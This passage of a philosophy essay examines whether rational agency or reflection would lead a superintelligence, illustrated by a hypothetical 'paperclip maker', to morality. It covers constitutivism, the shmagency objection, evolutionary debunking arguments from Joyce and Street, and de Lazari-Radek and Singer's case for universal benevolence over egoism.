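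Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. Korsgaard argues that in understanding the question, you have already recognised that you and the stranger are both persons. So the stranger's objection gives you a reason to stop, just as your objection would give your tormentor a reason to stop.

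Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public. One difficulty is that I can understand a reason without sharing it. Two poker players may understand each other's reasons perfectly, but neither has any reason to help the other win. Korsgaard is right that it is nearly impossible to hear words in a language one knows as mere noise, but the paperclip maker could understand a plea for mercy and use it to predict where people will hide. Ben-Moshe uses Adam Smith's account of moral sentiments to defend a more modest version of Korsgaard's conclusion, but a machine might not have those sentiments.

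In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) gives a different answer to someone who values only her own humanity. If humanity were a valuable possession, like intelligence, a person might prize her own and ignore everyone else's. Korsgaard thinks Kant saw it as a kind of standing, like citizenship. If I can vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that other citizens can vote too. Similarly, when I treat my ends as worth pursuing just because they are mine, I claim the standing to make things valuable, and I must grant that standing to everyone with the same capacity.

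The new argument avoids the difficulty about sharing reasons, but it compares agents to citizens, who can vote because they already belong to the same state. The egoist denies that she and I belong to anything like a state. The paperclip maker may not even make the first claim, that it has the power to make its ends valuable by choosing them. It might treat paperclips as good in themselves and itself as a tool for making them, and let itself be replaced and scrapped if a better machine came along.

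### Smith's claim that rational agents would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what I have reason to do is what a fully rational version of me would want me to do. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires as coherent and unified as possible. If I want to help my neighbour, my cousin and a sick colleague, I might reflect that a general desire to help people in need would make better sense of all three desires. I would then have some desire to help a stranger too.

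Smith claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He accepts that if they would not, nobody has reasons of this kind. But coherence alone doesn't seem enough to produce agreement. Two novelists could remove every inconsistency from their drafts and still have different books. The paperclip maker has only one final goal, so its desires are already about as unified as they can be.

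In later work Smith tried to show what rational agents would agree on. An ideal agent is very good both at knowing the world and at satisfying its desires. A desire to believe something comforting regardless of the evidence would make these two abilities conflict, so the ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own thinking. Because thinking takes time, it must also want to protect and help its later self. Smith argues that it would be arbitrary to stop there, so the ideal agent would want to protect and help all other agents as well. But the paperclip maker may have a reason to stop there, because it relies on its later self to finish its calculations and might not rely on people for anything.

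Even real convergence might not be good for humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover some cosmic purpose and give up their earlier desires in order to pursue it. Humans might be irrelevant to this purpose. A machine designed to be friendly could then lose its friendliness through its own reasoning.

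### Why be an agent?

Gewirth, Korsgaard and the later Smith all try to derive requirements from what it is to be an agent, a strategy called *constitutivism*. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, compares agency to chess. The rules of chess determine how a bishop may move, but they give me no reason to follow them unless I have a reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents must have. If we tell the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can reply that it is happy with "shmactions" and ask why it should care about being an agent.

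Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can stop playing chess while we consider whether to play, but we can't stop being agents while we consider whether to be agents, because only agents weigh reasons. Even someone who takes a sleeping pill is exercising agency until the pill works. So if the shmagent really wants a reason to be an agent, it already is one, and if it is only making the right sounds, it isn't raising an objection.

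Enoch anticipated this reply and suggested that one might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. People sometimes play chess that way, perhaps because someone is forcing them. Ferrero answers that a person can pretend to play chess without really playing, but nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself an action.

Other philosophers think the shmagent's question matters less than it seems. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's basic norm comes from.

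Ferrero's reply works against anyone who sincerely asks the question, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence that never asks it. Ferrero grants that the standards of agency can mean nothing to some beings, but says these beings pose no philosophical challenge because they can't take part in an argument. They could still run factories and armies. Ferrero also sees no reason to expect them to behave much like agents. But companies build AI systems to do the work of human agents and keep the ones that do it well, so it would not be surprising if even an AI to which those standards mean nothing behaved much like an agent.

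Ferrero does not try to show that agency leads to any particular moral requirement. Whether it does depends largely on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that chooses effective means to its goals, the paperclip maker is certainly one, but its agency doesn't commit it to respecting anyone. Respect for others follows much more easily if an agent must also see itself as one person among others, but by that definition the paperclip maker might not be an agent, even if it outdid everyone at science and war.

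### What a machine that respected agents would do

The philosopher David Chalmers has remarked that if Kant was right that a fully rational being would be fully moral, and if rationality grows with intelligence, then an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" with it. The resulting superintelligences would presumably be benign. Chalmers adds that the rationality Kant had in mind may not grow with intelligence, and his own sympathies are closer to David Hume, who thought that reason cannot tell us what to want. He also mentions a drawback if the Kantian view is right: designers would find it harder to control the values of later systems.

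A machine that respected agents would still fall short of universal benevolence. Gewirth's principle forbids it to take away people's freedom and well-being, and requires it to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, but only when it can do so without a comparable loss to itself. It could therefore probably refuse to give up 10 units of well-being so that a stranger could gain 15. In one respect this would be safer for humans than benevolence, because a superintelligence that maximised pleasure might rebuild our brains to make us happier, whereas one that followed Gewirth's principle would need our consent.

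Gewirth's principle is also mainly about agents, and a mouse in pain may not be one in his sense. He gave animals and young children some rights, in proportion to how close they come to full agency. Korsgaard goes further and, against Kant, counts all sentient animals as ends in themselves. In the 1992 lectures, she describes pain as an animal's perception that something threatens it, and argues that an animal's cries can give us reasons just as a person's words can. Anyone who doubts that a stranger's plea gives them a reason will also doubt that an animal's cries do.

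Some of these arguments are also harder to apply to machines because they depend on how much humans need each other. Kant argued that a prosperous man who would neither harm others nor help them can't consistently want everyone to live by the same rule, because he may need help himself one day. A superintelligence with its own power stations and many spare copies of itself might never need help, so it could want everyone to be indifferent to others without contradicting itself.

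Gewirth's argument has a similar weakness, because what I must grant to others depends on what I must claim for myself. Kornai and colleagues point out that beings who could restart after dying, with little or no loss, might not care much about laws against murder. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that a prudent agent must claim what agents in general need, not just what its own projects need. If so, the paperclip maker would have to respect our need for food and safety even though it doesn't eat and has backups. If it had to claim only what its own projects need, it might conclude that it owed us only a supply of electricity.

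## How does natural selection threaten our claim to moral knowledge?

Sidgwick, Nagel and Parfit all relied at some point on what seems evident after careful thought. But natural selection may have made certain moral beliefs feel obvious because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. If so, the feeling may be a poor guide to whether the beliefs are true. Evolutionary debunking arguments develop this suspicion.

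### The Napoleon pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce explains the idea with an invented case in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). You have always believed that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. You then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this, and that another pill would have made you equally sure he won. This doesn't show that your belief is false, and Napoleon did lose. But you have no right to be confident until you have checked a history book.

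*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. One species is, so a person who took the pill would have a true belief by luck. Philosophers call the discovery that you took such a pill an *undercutting defeater*, because it removes your grounds for a belief without giving you grounds for the opposite one. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) gives a more ordinary example. If I learn that I am red-green colour-blind, I should stop trusting my impression that a wall is green, though it may well be green.

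In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the part of the pill. The argument has two premises:

- **Causal premise:** Natural selection explains why people hold the moral beliefs they do.
- **Epistemic premise:** Natural selection does not track moral truth. It favoured these beliefs because they helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true.

The conclusion is that the beliefs lack justification.

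The epistemic premise would be false of many other beliefs. Selection also shaped our ability to notice boulders and predators, but it favoured people who got things right. Sinclair explains in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that judgments about boulders helped our ancestors partly because they matched where the boulders were, whereas on Joyce's account moral judgments helped only because of how they made people behave.

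The causal premise also needs care, because nobody inherits the belief that insider trading is wrong. Joyce thinks we evolved the capacity to use moral concepts, such as guilt and fairness, rather than specific moral beliefs. He therefore changes the example to a pill that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, where events unrelated to him determine which ones. You should trust those beliefs no more than the belief in the original example.

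### Street's evidence

The best-known debunking argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts with judgments that people make across many times and cultures, and asks why we make these rather than their opposites. The table gives four of her six pairs, with the usual evolutionary explanations.

| Common judgment | Reversed judgment | Why selection would favour the common one |
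|---|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it | Creatures that avoid danger live to reproduce |
| I owe more to my own children than to strangers | I owe more to strangers | Children carry copies of their parents' genes |
| If someone treats me well, I have a reason to do the same for them | I have a reason to harm them | Those who return help tend to receive more of it |
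| If someone deliberately harms me, I have a reason to shun or punish them | I have a reason to seek them out and reward them | Those who put up with harm invite more of it |

The reversed judgments are logically possible, but creatures that lived by them would run off cliffs and attack their own young. If most cultures accepted them anyway, that would be strong evidence that selection had little influence on our values. Chimpanzees provide further evidence that selection did influence them. They seem to feel that they should protect their offspring and help other chimpanzees that groom them or share food.

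Street thinks that people inherit *basic evaluative tendencies*, which are unreflective pulls towards some response, rather than full judgments, which a person can put into words and question. A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks. Genes can pass on the pull, but accepting the principle "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends much more on upbringing and culture. So selection shaped our judgments only indirectly, through these tendencies.

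It is enough for her argument that our considered judgments would have been very different if the tendencies had been different. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If we had evolved as they did, we might not condemn anyone for infanticide. Charles Darwin made a similar point in 1871, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. He wrote that if people lived exactly as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

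Street admits that all this is partly speculation and warns against assuming that every human trait is an adaptation. She claims only that her philosophical conclusions follow if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that her hypotheses and Joyce's are doubtful on empirical and theoretical grounds.

McKay thinks moral knowledge would still be under threat if, as the critics say, our moral beliefs came mainly from culture, because cultures also favour beliefs that spread, whether or not they are true. For example, the belief that contraception is immoral can spread because people who hold it have more children. Street likewise says that her dilemma doesn't depend on Darwin's theory, since any good scientific explanation of our values that left out moral truth would raise the same problem. So finding mistakes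 in the evolutionary explanation isn't enough to rescue moral knowledge. A better explanation would also have to allow that people could have discovered some moral truths.

### Street's dilemma

Realists have to explain how natural selection relates to moral truths that hold independently of our attitudes. Street argues that they face a problem whether they assert or deny a relation.

Suppose there is no relation between natural selection's influence on our values and the moral truth. Sharon Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. Selection might likewise have pushed us towards the moral truth, but there are countless possible sets of values, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors have children were also correct. So most of our value judgments would probably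 be off track.

Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, identifies two assumptions behind the charge of coincidence, neither of which is about evolution. The first is that moral facts have no causal influence on what we believe, and the second is that many different moral views are coherent. The second matters especially for a superintelligence, because if only one set of values were coherent, a careful reasoner could find it just by removing contradictions.

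Selection may have favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Parfit suggested to Street that just as evolution gave cheetahs speed and giraffes long necks, perhaps it gave us the ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this kind of explanation the *tracking account*. It is meant to explain why some of our ancestors out-reproduced others, so it has to compete with other scientific explanations.

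Her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, holds that our evaluative tendencies helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, whether or not those tendencies matched any moral truth. A reflex pulls your hand off a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. The feeling that one favour calls for another works similarly, although a person can also reflect on it.

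The tracking account and the adaptive link account give different explanations of why parents care for their children. According to the tracking account, parents really ought to care for their children, and our ancestors had more descendants because they recognised this truth. According to the adaptive link account, parents who felt that they ought to care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. The second explanation is simpler because it explains the behaviour without the moral truth. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how missing an independent moral truth could injure anyone in the way that a fire can burn someone who fails to notice it. The ability to detect a truth also uses energy, which is wasted if detecting that truth doesn't help an animal survive or reproduce. Most animals, for example, would waste energy on an organ that detected very low-frequency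 electromagnetic waves.

The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many people now reject. Humans are strongly inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This probably helped our ancestors, because those they favoured were more likely to be relatives or to return the help. A realist who thinks the inclination is mistaken can't say that it evolved because it is correct. The tracking account does equally little to explain why people don't make other possible judgments, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

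This part of the argument seems strong, at least for the simple tendencies we share with other animals. A convinced realist could accept that we don't need a moral truth to explain why parents love their children. An adaptive link is a less obvious explanation for why people came to condemn slavery in distant countries. They may have thought about it and seen that it was wrong.

### Can reflection correct the error?

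Perhaps people can correct for natural selection's influence on their values by thinking hard about them, as a sailor with a compass can correct for the wind and reach Bermuda. A superintelligence could do far more of this thinking than we can, so the hope that it would reason its way to benevolence depends heavily on whether such thinking can correct for that influence.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she denies that it works like a compass, whose reading doesn't depend on the wind. When we reflect on a value, we have to rely on other values to assess it. Suppose I notice that I care less about foreigners and decide that this is unjustified because a person's birthplace is morally arbitrary. I have then relied on the judgment that arbitrary differences should not affect how much people matter. I can question that judgment too, but only by relying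 on another.

*Reflective equilibrium* is the method of adjusting our judgments and principles until they fit together. Street argues that if nearly all the judgments we started with were off track, we have been using unreliable judgments to assess other unreliable judgments.

Making our moral beliefs consistent won't solve this problem by itself. Suppose I believe that I may put my own children first, and also that I must give everyone's good equal weight in every decision. I have to give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. One consistent reasoner might extend her concern to strangers, while another might conclude that strangers never mattered as much as he had thought.

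How much reflection helps depends on how accurate our starting judgments are. If we settled a yes-or-no moral question by majority vote among three intuitions, each right 70 percent of the time and with independent errors, we would be right about 78 percent of the time. If each were right only 30 percent of the time, we would be right about 22 percent of the time. If all three came from the same evolved bias, their agreement would add nothing. Moral reasoning is more than counting votes, but it may similarly magnify the accuracy or error of its starting points. Street's pessimism about reflection therefore requires our starting judgments to be mostly wrong, not merely imperfect.

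William FitzPatrick denies that she has shown this. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong can give reasons, such as the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If realism is true, these features may make trafficking wrong, and recognising this may be why the person believes it is wrong. FitzPatrick calls such thinking *autonomous* because it follows its own standards rather than the promptings of natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that our tools of reflection are contaminated only if evolution has saturated all our moral thinking, which a realist need not accept at the start of the debate. Even if Darwin's bees became rational, some might ask whether they had good reason to kill their brothers.

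McKay replies that nobody can begin to reflect on whether trafficking is wrong without some prior notion of what makes actions wrong. If evolution supplied that notion, the reflection isn't independent of evolution, and if earlier reflection supplied it, the same question arises about that earlier reflection. He imagines a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. One of them assures him that careful reflection on the data will lead him to the right conclusions. But reflection can't make the data accurate, and the scientist can correct the errors only if he has reliable information from somewhere else.

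Both critics have a point. Street's reply about reflection shows only that if evolution distorted the values we start from, the conclusions we reach by reflecting on them are probably distorted too. It provides no new evidence that our values are mistaken. But giving reasons doesn't answer McKay's question either. Someone who condemns trafficking because it causes suffering relies on the judgment that suffering is bad, and we would expect natural selection to produce an aversion to suffering.

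Realists often compare moral knowledge to physics and mathematics. The ability to understand quantum theory did not help our distant ancestors survive; it is a byproduct of abilities that evolved for other purposes. If moral insight is also a byproduct of general intelligence, a superintelligence should have more of it than we do. Street thinks that grasping independent moral truths would take a highly specialised ability, which could no more arise by accident than the human eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that ordinary critical reasoning, applied to concepts such as fairness, might be enough.

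That seems a fair answer, but physics started from more reliable beliefs. McKay points out that it grew from simple beliefs about quantities and causes, and selection did favour true beliefs of that kind, because primates that got them wrong died sooner. Physicists can also run experiments that show an elegant theory is false. A superintelligence could run much better ones, but it is hard to imagine an experiment to test whether a stranger's good counts as much as mine.

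A reasoner might avoid McKay's problem if it could find a starting point that didn't depend on evolved values. Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to find one in agency, and if either had succeeded, Street's claim that reflection always works from contaminated values would be false. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau look for one in our concepts. They think anyone who understands cruelty and wrongness can know that cruelty is wrong, much as anyone who understands what a mermaid is can know that mermaids have tails. McKay objects that knowing this doesn't show that mermaids exist. If wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, the paperclip maker can agree that all cruelty is wrong and still deny that killing people for paperclips is cruel.

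A superintelligence could correct many moral errors without solving this problem. It could use better science to expose the false biological claims behind some racist beliefs, and it would notice inconsistencies that we overlook. But if it started from human values and those were badly mistaken, it might carry the error further than we could. If it started out valuing paperclips, careful reflection might only give it a more refined account of their value.

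### Joyce's scepticism and Street's constructivism

Joyce concludes that we have "no grounds one way or another" for our moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his reasoning to the usual view of belief in witches. We can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any, so their beliefs give us no reason to think there were. If we can also explain all our moral beliefs without supposing that any are true, we should suspend judgment about them. Even the belief that torture is wrong would be unjustified, though it might be true.

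Sinclair objects that a belief can be justified even if its truth plays no part in explaining it. I am justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused my belief. This example does little to undermine Joyce's argument, because past sunrises are good evidence of future ones. Sinclair's moral example is better. Suppose I think Jones's act of torture is wrong because it causes unwanted agony. If causing agony is what makes the act wrong, then my judgment responds to the right feature of it, even if evolution explains why I make moral judgments at all. Sinclair admits that this assumes a moral truth, but he thinks the burden of proof is on the debunker. So Joyce has not proved that moral beliefs are unjustified, but Sinclair's argument offers little reassurance to someone who already doubts them.

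Street finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgments are mistaken, so she rejects the realism that led to this result. On her constructivist view, something is a reason for me if I would still judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium. It is then no coincidence that breaking my leg is bad and that evolution led me to think so, because evolution gave me the attitudes that make it bad. She argues that the badness of pain also depends on our attitudes.

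On this view, people can still make moral mistakes. If I think outsiders deserve worse treatment, but that judgment would not survive comparison with the rest of my values, I am wrong. Reflection is also a good method again, because it no longer has to reach truths beyond our attitudes.

If Joyce is right, a superintelligence that fully understood where moral beliefs come from would suspend judgment about morality, so morality would give it no reason to help us. If Street is right, it could know a great deal about what it ought to do, but this would be knowledge of what its own values imply.

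### Caligula without mistakes

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents with bizarre or repugnant values who have made no error of fact or logic. One wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Another is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun. Street accepts that, on her view, this Caligula has every reason to torture people and would not find a mistake in his values however long he thought about them.

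Such characters need careful description. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be less coherent than he sounds if his preferences change at midnight. He would happily schedule an agonising operation for Tuesday, then bitterly regret it when the day came. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. The paperclip maker avoids this problem because its one goal is the same every day.

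Many philosophers think that Caligula must be making a mistake, and see this as a reason to reject constructivism. A more ordinary case poses just as much of a problem. Suppose a man feels no concern for a drowning child, and nothing else he values requires him to help. Street's view seems to imply that he has no reason to save the child, even if he could do so without sacrificing anything.

Her view still lets us stop Caligula, because our own values give us excellent reasons to do so, whatever reasons his values give him. But if she is right, we have to give up the hope that enough clear thinking would make him stop on his own, and optimists have the same kind of hope for a superintelligence.

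### Debunking all of morality or part of it

Street's and Joyce's debunking arguments are *global*, meaning they apply to moral judgments in general. *Selective* debunking arguments apply only to some moral judgments, and Dale and Saad mention ones against egoism, retribution and favouring our own species.

Reflection works much better against a selective argument than a global one. If evolution distorted only my desire for revenge, I can use my other moral judgments to assess that desire, just as McKay's scientist could correct one bad batch of data if he had a good one. A global argument casts doubt on all my moral judgments, so I have no reliable ones to use. This is a problem even for designers who admit they don't know what is right and tell an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgment, so a sufficiently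 ambitious global argument would undermine it too.

Anyone who uses evolution to discredit only some moral beliefs also has to show that the remaining beliefs have a better origin. It isn't enough that those beliefs brought no reproductive advantage. Shafer-Landau proposes that evolution probably did not distort the belief that all people have equal moral value, because holding it has no clear reproductive advantage. But selection also made our eyesight reliable. If selection didn't produce a moral intuition, McKay argues, we need some other explanation of how that intuition came to track the truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need such an explanation because they use evolution to discredit egoism while continuing to trust the axiom of benevolence.

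## Does evolution discredit self-interest but leave benevolence standing?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already offered such an explanation in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They accept much of Street's case against everyday moral beliefs, but they think universal benevolence survives it and rational egoism does not. If they are right, the theory Street used against objective ethics would settle Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartial concern.

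### How the argument works

De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for trusting an intuition:

- Careful reflection leaves us convinced that it is self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers independently agree.
- No plausible explanation traces it to evolution, or to any other process that does not track the truth.

Only the condition about origins goes beyond Sidgwick's own tests. Since egoism and benevolence both seemed self-evident to him, it has to separate them.

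Natural selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their families. In a reply to critics, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek add that we would also expect people to care about members of the small groups, typically of no more than 200, in which our ancestors lived, but not about outsiders who will never do anything for them. Food given to such outsiders doesn't go to one's own children, so ancestors who treated everyone's good as equal would probably have left fewer descendants. Some people still believe in universal benevolence, and that belief needs a different explanation.

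De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the explanation is reason. Like other realists, they compare moral insight to physics, and treat both as by-products of an ability that helped our ancestors solve life-threatening problems. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, quotes their suggestion that reason "comes as a package": our ancestors could have had either the whole package, including the ability to grasp moral truths, or a much more limited one that lacked some very useful abilities. The whole package was an advantage overall, even if it sometimes led people to conclusions that left them with fewer descendants.

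This would settle the 10-for-15 case, where Sidgwick thought I had reason both to help and to refuse. If my sense that I may put myself first comes from natural selection, it no longer supports refusing, and I should help.

Parfit thought the debunking argument had some force, but he resisted this conclusion. He imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Saving the stranger would make the outcome only slightly better, so he thought your strong reason to save yourself could outweigh the weak moral reason to save her. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that she has an even stronger reason to hope you will save her, and that your reason looks stronger only from your own standpoint. They think the evolutionary argument makes that standpoint less likely to be the rational one.

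They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". They propose a rule for breaking ties. When two widely shared intuitions conflict and only one has an explanation unrelated to truth, we should put more trust in the other. Hooker (2016) explains in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* that they don't claim an intuition must be true if evolution can't account for it.

The condition about independent agreement also raises some problems. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers in support of benevolence. Crisp objects that these traditions mostly base kindness on social roles or reciprocity, not on counting everyone's good equally. An egoist could equally point out that the same traditions treat some self-love as reasonable.

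### Darwin's bees and Sidgwick's answer

Victorian writers had already argued about whether evolution threatens morality. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people who lived like hive bees. They would feel bound to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The writer Frances Cobbe was appalled, because she thought Darwin's theory would reduce morality to the "provincial prejudice" of one small planet.

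In an 1872 review of Cobbe's work, Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution" to overpopulation. Darwin doubted this because many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls.

Sidgwick gave a more general answer in 1876, which Lillehammer examines in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. Sidgwick argued that if we distrusted our moral faculty just because it developed over a long time, we would have to distrust all our other faculties too, including the ones that led us to the theory of evolution. Lillehammer thinks this misses the worry that our moral beliefs could easily have turned out very different. But beliefs about simple arithmetic or solid objects would probably have been much the same in a wide range of evolutionary histories, because any creature needs them to find its way around.

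De Lazari-Radek and Singer prefer to rely on Sidgwick's axioms. They hold that the example of the bees may cast doubt on particular rules, such as the rule against killing one's brothers, but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence. Intelligent bees might fail to grasp that principle, but they might also fail to grasp some truths of mathematics, and that would give us no reason to doubt mathematics. This is a good reply if we do grasp the principle, but Street asks how we could know that we do.

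It is also unclear how a superior bee would apply the principle. The bee would have to work out whether its brothers can enjoy their lives and how much the rest of the hive gains from their deaths. If the hive gained enough, an impartial bee might keep killing its brothers, with a better justification than before.

### Could benevolence have an unreliable source of its own?

Hauskeller objects that a belief can lack an evolutionary explanation without being true. If people came to believe in universal benevolence as a by-product of reasoning, we can explain their belief without supposing that they hold it because it is true. Street made a similar point about parents who feel they ought to look after their children.

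One reply is that reasoning generally leads to true beliefs, but this is easier to show for arithmetic than for ethics. Crisp argues that the usefulness of mathematical ability does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12, so the usefulness of self-interest need not make us doubt egoism. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that arithmetical ability would not have helped our ancestors if it had given them wrong answers, whereas holding true moral principles brought no such advantage.

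This seems right, but it causes a problem for benevolence too. An ancestor who reasoned badly about the moral claims of strangers would have been at no disadvantage, and might have had more children. So selection did not directly favour accurate moral reasoning. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have to assume that the ability selected for solving practical problems also recognises moral truths, and that it remains reliable when nothing checks its results.

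Belief in benevolence might also have spread for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Hooker suggests that it may have become popular because it was associated with a perfectly impartial and loving God. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes, 2019) draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people usually have a moral feeling first and find reasons for it afterwards. If Haidt is right, an evolved sympathy for people who suffer could have produced the conviction that everyone's good counts equally, and philosophers could have added the arguments later.

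These are only possibilities, but the belief that pure reason revealed the principle is also a conjecture about where the principle came from. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) observes that philosophers' opinions about which beliefs evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold. He is equally wary of confident claims that evolution can't explain a belief and speculative stories that it can.

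### Would selection favour egoism?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument requires that evolution explain egoism but not benevolence. Crisp, Kahane and Hooker all doubt that it explains egoism. Selection also favours some sacrifices for relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother. On average we share half of our genes with a full brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so saving two brothers or eight cousins would preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose, and selection would favour the sacrifice if it saved one more relative.

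The table assumes that everyone has the same life ahead of them, and that I don't care about my relatives enough for their deaths to make my own life much worse.

| Whom can I save? | Best for my genes | Rational egoism | Universal benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myself or three brothers | My brothers (3 × ½ = 1½) | Myself | My brothers |
| Myself or nine cousins | My cousins (9 × ⅛ = 1⅛) | Myself | My cousins |
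| Myself or two strangers | Myself | Myself | The strangers |

Natural selection favours treating brothers and cousins as benevolence recommends, and strangers as egoism recommends. Crisp concluded that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence, because evolution would not lead us to expect either view.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that selection would not produce pure egoism. But they argue that pursuing one's own interests usually helps to spread one's genes, since people must stay alive to have and raise children. Most parents also love their children, so even an egoist has a strong interest in how they fare. Sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers usually makes one less likely to pass on one's genes. They therefore deny that egoism and benevolence are equally far from what selection favours.

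Hooker's example is an exception to this overlap between self-interest and reproduction. Jack is too old to have more children. He can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Selection would favour helping his daughter, the only one of the three likely to give him more descendants, whereas egoism implies that he should help himself. Common-sense morality may imply that he should help his mother, if she would benefit much more than the others. Hooker thinks evolution can't readily explain the last intuition, so some of common-sense morality may also escape the evolutionary argument. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the example but argue that it supports their view, because universal benevolence also requires giving the large benefit rather than the small one.

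The reply about overlap explains why people so often *act* like egoists, but the dualism is about what they have reason to do. Kahane points out that benevolence itself implies that my own good gives me reasons, so that belief is no threat to it. The belief that my own good and my family's should come first does conflict with benevolence, and evolution explains it well. Egoism is the stronger claim that *only* my own good gives me reasons. Few people believe this, and evolution may explain why, because a thoroughgoing egoist would probably have done badly in a small, close-knit community.

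If evolution discredits any of these beliefs, it discredits ordinary partiality the most. Egoism loses some support, because part of its appeal is the feeling that I have special reason to pursue my own good. But an egoist can say that he reached his principle by thinking about that feeling and making it consistent, much as a utilitarian starts from sympathy and extends it to everyone.

### Does the origin of a principle matter?

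Andes raises the more basic objection that debunking is irrelevant to the dualism, given the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer share with Sidgwick. He argues that evolution debunks either both egoism and benevolence or neither.

On that view, a person can see that a self-evident principle is true just by understanding it properly. If Sidgwick saw the truth of egoism in this way, it shouldn't matter that natural selection would have inclined him to believe it anyway. Sidgwick thought the history of our moral intuitions was as irrelevant to ethics as the history of our perception of space is to geometry.

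But a principle may only *seem* self-evident, and its history could then be a reason to doubt it. As Lillehammer notes, Sidgwick later allowed that an origin could discredit an apparently self-evident belief if beliefs with that origin are more likely to be false than true. So Andes is right that an intuitionist can't exempt benevolence from questions about its history. But the history of egoism might be more suspicious than that of benevolence, or the reverse, so discrediting one wouldn't necessarily discredit the other.

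Crisp has come to a similar view. In his 2025 article, which borrows the title of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, he says that he is now more inclined to debunk egoism than utilitarianism. He compares two choices. In the first, the options involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that this difference is a reason to choose the option with more happiness. In the second, I can make things go better for me and worse for an innocent stranger, or the reverse, with everything else equal. Egoism implies that I should favour myself, but Crisp is much less confident that reason requires this.

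Crisp's comparison of the wasteful planet with the unselfish one supports the same conclusion. His argument is plausible, but it depends very little on evolution. He says that biological and cultural evolution have made people both somewhat benevolent and somewhat self-interested, and he decides between the two by contrasting value with identity. Accepting that contrast requires no knowledge of natural selection, and an egoist who thinks identity matters can reject it without disputing any evolutionary claim. Crisp also leaves the question open. Because many equally well-placed philosophers disagree with him, he thinks he should suspend judgment even about views that still seem true to him.

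### Is pain bad?

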